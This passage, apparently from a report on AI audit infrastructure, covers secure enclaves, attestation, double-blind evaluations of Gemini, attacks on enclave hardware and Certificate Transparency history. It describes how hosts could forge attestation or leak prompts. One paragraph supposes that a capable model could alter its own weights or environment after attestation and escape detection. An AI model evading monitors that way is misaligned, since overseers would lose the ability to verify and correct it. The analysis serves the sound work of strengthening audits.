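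A distant party can then ask for evidence, a procedure known as remote attestation. It sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the register's value. Without the random number, a host could save a report made while running the right software and send it again after switching to something else. The distant party checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificates, and compares the register's value with the one it expected. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same exchange for Nvidia's GPUs, except that the distant party downloads the expected hashes from Nvidia.

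A matching hash shows that the expected software is running, but not what that software does. Outsiders can check what it does if the publisher releases the source code and makes the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. They can then read the code, compile it, and confirm that the compiled file's hash matches the one in the report. If the source code is secret, the report shows only that the same unknown program ran each time.

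The layers that the chip hashes at startup normally don't include the weights. Instead, the program hashes the weights when it loads them and puts the result in a part of the report reserved for such data. The chip signs whatever the program puts there, so readers can rely on the hash only if they have checked that the program calculates it correctly.

An enclave can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable to an insider. Many enclaves now hold a whole operating system, and cloud companies often manage them with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside such an enclave with full privileges. Their system therefore checks the hash of the program that runs the model, gives the decryption keys only to that program, and prevents anyone from copying the program's memory.

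### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl and colleagues designed a complete audit around these reports. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code and the test prompts. The audit then goes as follows:

1. *Preparing the model.* An enclave starts, creates a new pair of keys, and includes the public one in its signed report. The developer checks the report and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave compresses the model, hashes both versions, and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other. The developer can skip this step if the full model fits in the enclave.
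2. *Running the audit.* A second enclave starts in the same way. The developer sends it the compressed weights, and the auditor sends the code and prompts. The enclave runs the test in a restricted area, where neither the model nor the audit code can interfere with the hashing and signing. The audit code produces a single result, such as a harmful-reply rate of 3.7 percent.
3. *Publishing the record.* The enclave signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and prompts to the result, and sends it to a transparency log.
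4. *Serving the public.* A third enclave downloads the earlier records and loads the developer's model. If the model's hash does not match the records, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise a user can send an encrypted prompt and get back a reply with a signed statement that names the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The paper is inconsistent about step 3. In the main text, the signature covers the result, but in the detailed listing, the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit materials and publishes the result separately. In that version, a dishonest host could change the result from 3.7 to 1.7 percent before it reaches the log, and the signature would still be valid. Including the result in the signed data would fix this.

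The design also does not solve the problem of repeated runs. The host controls the enclave's network connection, so it could block the record of a bad run and start again. The usual remedy is to log every run before it begins, which would be easy to add because each enclave already publishes its own report before it loads anything.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising, and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed 16-bit version on a GPU.

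| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from 58.9 to 51.4 percent to the model's compression and to a shorter limit on its input. The enclave did not cause the drop, since the compressed model scored about the same on ordinary processors. Each score is based on 500 questions and has a margin of error of more than four points.

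One of the paper's cost ratios is misleading. The paper puts the cost of the prototype at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first ratio is correct (5.80 / 2.61), but the second compares the ordinary processor with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12) and leaves out the enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

Most of that comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. On the same four cores, the enclave made the model only 10 percent slower. The price doubled because Amazon's enclaves needed an eight-core machine but could use only four of the cores.

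Even a 48-fold overhead would not matter much for a single audit. If the 1,000 replies in the running example have 100 tokens each, the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. Memory was the bigger problem. Even this small model had to be shrunk to fit, and leading models are many times larger. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs would solve the memory problem and might cut the overhead to a factor of five.

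### Enclaves with GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation (H100 and H200), including the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300). The processor's enclave checks the GPU's signed report, and the two then encrypt everything they send each other.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) traces the extra time to the transfer of data and commands between the processor and the GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed because the GPU does not encrypt its own memory. On a B300, for example, issuing one command takes 26 microseconds in confidential mode and 7.4 otherwise, and producing a token can take hundreds or thousands of commands. Most serving software avoids much of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single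 command.

Published measurements of the total slowdown vary widely. Besides Verma and Drean and Schambach and colleagues, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report figures, as do *The Serialized Bridge*, published by the enclave company Phala, and the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. Pour Demain's figures appear in OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of an event that the two organisations held in November.

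| Source | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 | Throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64 |
| Verma and Drean | Two models on one to eight B300s | From about 1% to over 100% more time per token |
| Khan and colleagues | B200 | Low single-digit percentage of throughput, if configured correctly |
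| *The Serialized Bridge* | Blackwell | 13 to 27% of throughput, or single digits after software changes |
| Pour Demain, in OpenMined's programme | Model with 744 billion parameters | 5 to 7% more time |

Software and load explain much of the spread. In Verma and Drean's tests, programs that Nvidia had adapted to confidential mode had as little as 1 percent overhead. The unadapted vLLM had about 30 percent overhead on a busy server and more than 100 percent on a quiet one. One cause is that vLLM has to wait for each finished token to arrive from the GPU before it can start the next. The adapted programs handle this waiting in a separate process. *The Serialized Bridge* found that a similar change recovered up to 92 percent of the lost performance.

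Verma and Drean have a commercial interest in these results because they work for Tinfoil, which sells hosting in enclaves. They also generally ran each test only once. But even if an enclave doubled the time an audit takes, the audit would still be much faster than one using FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs.

### Tests that look inside a model

Enclaves could also give auditors access that an API does not. Some tests need a model's internal activations, for example to find out whether it is hiding an ability. Developers rarely allow access to activations because they can reveal how a model works.

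Pour Demain tried such tests in Tinfoil's enclaves using vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that extracts a model's activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that confidential mode increased running time by 33 to 38 percent. The 33 percent figure is for GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. The 38 percent figure appears to come from another model, which they do not name.

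Nearly all of this overhead arises because vllm-lens has to stop the software from replaying recorded commands in order to copy activations. The processor then sends every command separately, and each one crosses the encrypted link. With replay turned off and no tool attached, confidential mode still added 33.1 percent.

The enclave caused less of the slowdown than the tool did. In the tests on the unnamed model, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and confidential mode. Runs took 3.5 times as long with the tool and 4.9 times as long with both. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers that an auditor wants to examine.

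An auditor who could export unlimited activations might learn enough to copy part of the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes a standard interface that provides useful measurements without releasing the raw weights, and a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for use, but the measuring tools still need to be built and tested. Trask and colleagues, who evaluated a version of Google's Gemini in an enclave, no longer see computing overhead as the main obstacle. However, they expect the largest models to need clusters of machines linked by encrypted connections.

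### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent uses tools such as email or a command line, so its evaluation has to record its actions as well as its replies. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) presents a system for this. It is intended for the "regulatory sandboxes" that the EU's AI Act requires, which are controlled settings for testing AI systems before release.

KNOX runs on an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology, and an Nvidia H100. One model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that it should need. A second model carries out the task, and a monitor blocks any call that is not next on the list. The monitor records every action and every refusal in a chain:

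cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of entry i, and cᵢ depends on all entries up to i. If anyone removes, changes or reorders an entry, the last value in the chain changes. The enclave signs that value, so a regulator needs to check only one hardware signature to know that the record of a run is complete. Entries for a model's output also include the hash of the model's weights. But the chain covers only one run, so it does not reveal repeated tests.

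Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three open models on 400 cases involving simulated services such as Gmail. It stopped every unauthorised tool call, as expected, because it blocks every departure from the plan, including harmless ones. Checking actions against privacy law was harder because it required another model's judgment. That model blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the tested models but only 81.8 percent of those by the third, and it allowed 90 to 96 percent of the lawful ones. The signed record proves which verdict the judging model gave, but that verdict may be wrong.

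KNOX added less than 1 percent to the running time, or 18 to 53 milliseconds on tasks that took between about three seconds and four minutes. This does not include the slowdown from the enclave itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7 percent based on earlier benchmarks.

KNOX sets separate limits for each task on what programs may request from the operating system. Intel's signed report does not directly prove that KNOX put those limits in place, because it mainly covers the software present at startup. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the limits to the hashes that the chip signs.

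### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

The main weakness of enclaves is physical access. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems and forge attestation reports. One of these attacks, *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, also undermined Nvidia's scheme, because a GPU's protection depends on the processor enclave it works with.

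A dishonest host with a stolen key could run any model on an unprotected machine and forge a report, with a valid signature, that the audited model ran in an enclave. Such a report can pass every check that a remote auditor makes. The host could also read the weights and test prompts that the two parties had sent believing nobody could see them.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to prevent attacks that require physical access, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security reduces the risk to its GPUs. No general remedy seems to have existed by October 2026, when Duddu and colleagues wrote that KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers had defences against these attacks.

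The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other tenants of the same cloud. But an audit may have to guard against the owner of the machine, and some designs claim more protection than the chips are meant to provide. Schnabl and colleagues intend their system to resist physical attackers. Their prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves rather than the attacked systems, but they name Intel's and AMD's as alternatives. Schambach and colleagues still assumed in 2026 that their Intel-based system could withstand an attacker who probes the memory. KNOX avoids the problem by excluding physical attacks from its threat model.

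Outsiders also have trouble judging how secure the hardware is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes Nvidia's scheme as complex, proprietary and poorly documented. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers enclaves a significant extra layer of defence. That seems right, because enclaves make attacks harder for a dishonest host that has to work remotely.

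The cryptographic findings of December 2026 may have made another attack possible. Intel's TDX reports rely on P-256, one of the signature methods now under suspicion. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could forge reports without touching the machine. An auditor can choose a safer method for its own signatures but cannot replace the one built into the attestation system.

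For now, who holds the machine matters as much as which chip it uses. The developer should not hold it, because it could forge a report to hide a bad result. An auditor that kept the machine in its own office could steal the weights. The best host is a third party that gains nothing from the score, keeps the machine under guard, and lets both sides inspect it. Many cloud companies do not qualify, because they develop models themselves or have invested in a developer. Amazon also designs the Nitro enclaves that it hosts, so an audit that uses them relies on one company for both the hardware and its custody.

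The auditor should also record the chip's identity when the host installs it, and reject reports from any other chip. Otherwise an attacker could sign a forged report with a key stolen from a different server.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which report to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the weights or prompts. The 2025 attacks affected both Intel and AMD enclaves, so each machine would still need a guard.

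None of this is likely to be enough when a government is the suspect. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found none adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

### From the audited model to the public one

If the enclave was sound and the guards did their job, the report proves that weights with a certain hash gave a harmful-reply rate of 3.7 percent in the test. The report would remain true even if the developer released different weights afterwards, as Meta did with Maverick and OpenAI with o3.

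To close this gap, the public service has to run in enclaves too, as in step 4 of Attestable Audits. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* mentions several proposals for such deployments, and parts of the technology already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for Intel processors and Nvidia's H100, combines signed reports from both chips with a public log of the software. In a test with Llama 3 8B, the time added by its own checks was less than 10 percent of the GPU's time for one pass through the model, excluding the enclave's overhead.

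The user's software has to compare the servers' attestation reports with the audit record. If a developer attests only some of its servers, replies from the others arrive without a valid report, and the software should treat them as coming from an unaudited model. The software should also check the system prompt and default settings, which caused some of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026.

Attestable Audits allows another mismatch, because a developer may audit the compressed model and serve the full one. The signed statement from step 1 proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype's tests, their accuracy differed by more than seven points. GPU enclaves can now hold very large models, so auditors should test the version that the public will use.

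Developers have less reason to accept enclaves for a public service than for an audit. A 30 percent overhead costs almost nothing on 1,000 prompts, but it could cost a large company a lot of money if applied to every customer's request. Custody is also harder to arrange. A neutral party can guard one audit machine, but a popular model runs on thousands of servers, which usually belong to the developer or its cloud partner. The party with the most to gain from forging a report would then have physical access to the machines that sign the reports.

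A cheaper arrangement would be to keep the audited weights in one guarded enclave and use them to check samples of the public service's replies. An inspector could buy replies through ordinary customer accounts, and the enclave could recompute them and use Token-DiFR to measure how far each token departs from the expected one. The regulator would not see the weights, and the developer would not know which customers were inspectors. But the developer would have to supply the seed and other inputs for the replies the inspector chose.

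## Field pilots of double-blind evaluation

A double-blind evaluation hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's prompts from the developer. An enclave can do both. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the usual arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. For example, an auditor who tests a closed model through its API gives the developer a copy of the test. Two trials have tried to protect both sides, one in 2024 with public material and one in 2026 with real secrets.

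### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial by OpenMined, staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

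The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. Each posted a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, and both organisations read and approved it. The enclave then ran the code on the actual model and questions, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 percent. The total excludes the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part, which the team said it wanted to assess but did not quantify.

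The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a secret model. Participants also found the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail. They wanted something as simple as the padlock icon browsers show for a secure website.

### The 2026 pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced a test of a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The technical report by Trask and colleagues identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two organisations tested it, one after the other.

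The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits because, as Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, companies should not "check their own homework on safety and security". Its prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The second evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

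Both tests used PySyft, OpenMined's free software for running code on data that the person who wrote the code cannot see. A double-blind evaluation with PySyft has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the test code.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
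3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the expected value.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can first upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, and may redact parts of the code.
6. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code. A tool called syft-restrict certifies that the redacted parts use only functions on an approved list. Each party then approves the code or refuses.
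7. After both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.

The pilot ran on a single H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. The technical report puts the computing overhead below 5 percent, but takes that figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. Schambach and colleagues measured much larger overheads on a similar GPU.

### Approving code that nobody can read

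Steps 5 and 6 deal with a problem that enclaves alone do not solve. An enclave normally protects one customer from the owner of the machine. Two customers can also use it to protect their data from each other, as long as both can read all the code. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each enter their balance.

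A model evaluation is harder because the code can be secret too. The code that runs Gemini shows how Google built the model, and the test code may show how the evaluator detects bad behaviour. If each party hides part of its code, neither can tell whether the other's hidden code copies its data to the outside.

The approved list is meant to settle this. Even a secret model's code consists of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, that public libraries such as PyTorch provide. None of these operations can open a network connection. If syft-restrict confirms that the hidden code uses only these operations, the evaluator knows that the code cannot send the prompts anywhere, even without knowing what it calculates.

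This solution only controls where data can go. Hidden code that contains only arithmetic could still run a more cautious model than the public gets. The evaluator couldn't tell this from the list, so the list protects the prompts but doesn't make the score more reliable.

Hidden test code could also leak part of the model's weights by encoding it in the score. A count of harmful replies to 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry only about ten bits, which is negligible next to the billions of bits in the weights. If the enclave releases full replies, the code could leak far more, so a developer should be stricter about hidden test code when the evaluator wants the transcripts.

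### Who saw what, and what they published

Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

In the general design, the enclave runs the whole benchmark and sends only summary figures to the evaluator. In the pilot, however, the replies left the enclave, and AVERI staff decrypted and judged them. AVERI could therefore notice problems that a summary would have hidden, but the enclave's signature could not cover the grading. If AVERI had set aside 20 harmful replies as technical errors, as in the running example, the hardware would have recorded nothing unusual.

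Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings", but the report covers the Singapore test in a few sentences and contains no findings about the model's safety. It gives neither a harmful-reply rate nor the number of prompts. OpenMined reports no scores in its announcement either, though it says that AVERI and MLCommons also posted their own accounts.

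Neither the technical report nor the two announcements include a score. The need for secrecy does not explain the omission, since a single percentage would reveal nothing useful about the prompts. The partners may have regarded the pilot as just a test of the method, but the argument for double-blind evaluation is that it produces scores the public can trust.

Publishing a hash of the prompts and grading rules would also have helped. The technical report labels the prompt collection version 1.0 and takes its hazard definitions from version 1.4. Both may be correct, but an outsider who later sees a score from this test could not tell exactly which rules produced it.

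### How strong the guarantee was

The technical report claims "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts stay hidden from the model's owner. The pilot used strong cryptography, but the report lists three limits, each of which makes the evaluators more dependent on Google.

First, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. To put every operation on the approved list, engineers would have had to run Gemini using only layers from open-source libraries, and the partners decided that this was too much work for the pilot. As a result, the prompts passed through some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect and the list did not restrict. The partners told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The program that served the model received its prompts through a channel that works only within one machine, so it did not need the network. This makes an accidental leak less likely but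 does not prove that the uninspected code could not send anything.

The second limit is that the evaluators could not verify for themselves that the enclave's operating system matched its public source code. They could confirm that it was Google's official version, and Google publishes the source code and the hashes that users should expect. But each build also takes a private signing key as an input, so nobody else can compile the source and get an identical file. The evaluators therefore had to rely on Google and on the outsiders who had validated its build process.

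The third and most serious limit is that a Google service signed and verified the enclave's attestation report. In the general design, each party checks the report itself and, in the words of Trask and colleagues, does not have to trust "a central verification service", but in the pilot the parties had to trust one. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Nvidia and Microsoft did the checking, and neither had supplied the model or the questions.

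The technical report says that an enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. This is less reassuring when the cloud company has an interest in the test. In this pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud, the operating system and the verification service, so a dishonest Google might have been able to vouch for a false report without help from Intel or Nvidia. The technical report also says that a cloud company could not read the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but the 2025 attacks extracted secret keys from the kind of Intel system that the pilot used.

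Even so, the prompts were safer than they would have been with an ordinary API. A developer that promises not to log an auditor's prompts can break the promise by accident, for example if an engineer forgets to switch off one of several logging systems. The logged prompts can then unintentionally end up in training data. In the pilot, the prompts never reached the ordinary servers where this could happen, so they were well protected against carelessness. They were less well protected against a determined developer, because someone at Google could still have deliberately built a leak and hidden it in the unread code or the verification service.

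The prompts should also be reusable, which is an advantage over the tests that exposed their questions. If nothing leaked, AVERI can give the same prompts to next year's model, and any change in the score will come from the model or from chance.

Google took less risk than its partners because its weights stayed in its own cloud, on a machine it could guard. The pilot therefore gives little evidence that a developer would send valuable weights to an enclave in a rival's data centre or a regulator's office.

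An enclave's signed hash seems unable to stop a very capable future model from changing its own weights or its test environment. Trask and colleagues speculate that such an attempt would make the hash stop matching and halt the machine at once, but their report also warns that an administrator who can log in could change the code after the enclave has signed its hash. A model that found a similar way in could do the same, and the signed hash would not show the change. Stopping such a model would take a separate monitor that keeps checking the software as it runs.

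### Did AVERI test the public model?

The technical report describes nothing that ties the weights in the enclave to the ones Google's customers use. Google streamed the weights into the enclave after launch, so the hashes taken at startup would not have covered them. The report gives no hash of the weights and does not mention the enclave calculating one.

Google DeepMind's announcement identifies the model in the pilot only as "a Gemini Flash Lite model". Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview from 17 June 2025, and the technical report does not specify whether the pilot used that preview or a later version. Nothing suggests that Google substituted another model, but a preview and a product with the same name can score very differently, as happened with Maverick and o3.

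Google could have published a signed hash of the weights, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, without revealing anything else about Gemini. The hash would have been most useful if Google had also let its customers check it against the public service.

AVERI could have made a rougher check without any change to that service. It could have bought a few hundred replies to non-secret prompts through the public API and sent them into the enclave. A method such as API-TAIL could then have measured inside the enclave how well the weights explained the replies, without showing AVERI the weights, though it could easily have missed an earlier version of the same model.

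The hardware may have differed as well. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* says the company trained the model on TPUs, its own chips. The pilot ran it on an Nvidia GPU. If the public service also runs on TPUs, rounding differences would sometimes make customers' replies differ from the enclave's. This should rarely affect an average score. But one of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 affected only TPUs, and a test on Nvidia hardware would have missed it.

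The model was also a low-risk choice for the developer. It was more than a year old when Google announced the pilot, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) had described a successor in March. A bad score would have done Google little harm and could not have delayed a release. The technical report calls the model "frontier-class", but it fitted on a single GPU. Pour Demain's enclave tests used a far larger model, but its weights were public, so its developer was not risking a secret.

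### Related programmes and later uses

In March 2026, NIST announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They will use the same software, PySyft, to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure how much AI raises productivity. The announcement does not name a model, a developer or a date for a first test.

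NIST also runs a simpler programme, AITE, which began in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have not seen, which NIST keeps in a closed-off environment. This addresses the same worry about leaked test questions, but developers have to trust NIST. The first tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

MedPerf, another MLCommons project, is a closer parallel to the Google pilot. It lets developers test medical AI on hospital data inside Google's enclaves. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the system exposes neither the patient data nor the model's code. Hospitals have a strong reason to accept the extra work, because privacy rules often prevent them from sharing records. An AI developer usually faces no such obstacle, since it can decline a double-blind evaluation and offer the auditor an ordinary API account instead.

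*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was testing enclaves for its customers' private prompts. If large developers build such services for commercial reasons, double-blind evaluations will need much less special engineering, and the audited model could run on the same system as the public one.

Miller also describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent the prompts to many AI providers and watched for attempts to use the secrets. After the test revealed a breach or misuse, the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. A prompt can leak before it reaches an enclave, so the episode does not show that anyone broke one. An evaluator could similarly plant invented facts among its reserved prompts and ask the developer's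 later models about them. Correct answers would prove a leak, though failing to get them would prove little.

### What willing partners leave untested

The pilot showed that a large developer, two evaluators and their lawyers could agree on a double-blind test and complete it. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. This is plausible and fits the 2024 trial, in which human work took 96 percent of the time. But the 2026 report does not give the number of hours or months the agreements took, so another evaluator could not use it to plan a budget.

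Everyone involved wanted the pilot to succeed. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an employer, and most of the others work for OpenMined or the evaluators. Andrew Trask, the first author, lists both Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. These ties do not make the report wrong, and its authors were open about the weaknesses, but the public has no account of the pilot's security from anyone outside the project.

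The report also does not mention any attempt to cheat. The system may still be secure, but a pilot without such attempts shows only that it works when both sides follow the rules. In a more demanding pilot, the partners would have two teams attack the system. One team, with the developer's access, would try to smuggle a planted prompt out through redacted code or to swap the weights after approval. The other, with the evaluator's access, would try to extract part of the model through the results. The partners would then publish how many attempts succeeded and how many the other side noticed.

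Even that would not reveal how a developer behaves when a bad score would cost it a lot of money. Google chose to take part, and could have withdrawn at any point before it approved the code. A developer with something to hide could refuse, offer an older model, or spend months on legal review until the product was on sale. Researchers could study that behaviour only in a programme where developers cannot choose which models to submit or when.

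AVERI itself sets a much higher standard for catching dishonest developers. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's four levels of assurance. The lowest requires a few weeks and limited non-public information. The highest, which is meant to detect possible deception, requires continuous auditing over several years with full access to the company's internal information. A double-blind evaluation could supply one piece of evidence for such an audit, but it limits what each party can see, and an auditor who suspects deception usually needs more access.

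## The record of signing and public logs in software

The longest record of how signatures and public logs perform in practice comes from browser makers and software distributors. They have used these tools against real attackers for more than a decade, whereas the double-blind trials involved only willing partners.

### From DigiNotar to public logs

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. Browsers accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust, so one compromised authority endangers every site.

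Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report on the break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, describes how an intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which somebody used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. That certificate was discovered only when its contents appeared publicly on 28 August.

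Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not say how many more there were. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out more false certificates. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched none of DigiNotar's official records. Of the four questions a skeptic may ask about a record, DigiNotar's logs failed on integrity and completeness. Nobody could reliably separate the good certificates from the bad ones, so all of them were blacklisted and the company went bankrupt, as De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)*.

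Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search and check for altered entries. It does not prevent false certificates, but it lets outsiders find them. According to the Certificate Transparency project's own guide, it works as follows:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the site and drafts a *precertificate*, which contains the same information as the final certificate but which browsers will not accept.
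2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
4. The visitor's browser looks for the timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the logs and alert site owners to new certificates in their names. Monitors also check that the logs have kept all their earlier entries.

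The logging rules have become stricter. Until 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) recommended that certificate authorities log each precertificate within 24 hours of issuing it. Since then, it has required them to log it before they issue the certificate itself. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, now logs even its test certificates. These practices are a working example of the rule that an auditor should log every run before it begins.

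### The case against Symantec

In September 2015, Google learned that an authority owned by Symantec had issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had never requested. SecurityWeek reported that the evidence came from the public logs, which Chrome already required for "extended validation" certificates, a type with stricter identity checks. Symantec said its staff had created the precertificate as a test, and its audit found 23 such test certificates.

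Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that, after Symantec's first audit, Google found several more certificates "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and reported another 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. The first audit had found less than 1 percent of the certificates Symantec eventually reported. Google told Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

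In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list identified more questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. CircleID (2017) reported Google's estimate that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates. eWEEK reported that Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, and complained that Google had singled it out although several certificate authorities were involved.

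The logs could not settle that argument, because a log entry shows that a certificate exists but not whether anyone checked the applicant properly. But they did give outsiders a reason to investigate and evidence that did not depend on Symantec's own audits.

Browsers then acted together. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome first rejected certificates that Symantec's old system had issued after 1 December 2017, then those issued before June 2016, which Chromium considered the riskiest. In October 2018, Chrome began to reject the rest. Google's logging requirement took effect in June 2016, so the riskiest certificates included those that Symantec had never had to log. By the time Chrome began rejecting certificates, Symantec had arranged to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

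### Enforcement and watchers

Browser makers could enforce the rules because an authority can sell almost no certificates once browsers reject them. Google still uses this power. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, a later Google post with the same title as Sleevi's, confirms that Chrome decided in May 2025 to remove its default trust in two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

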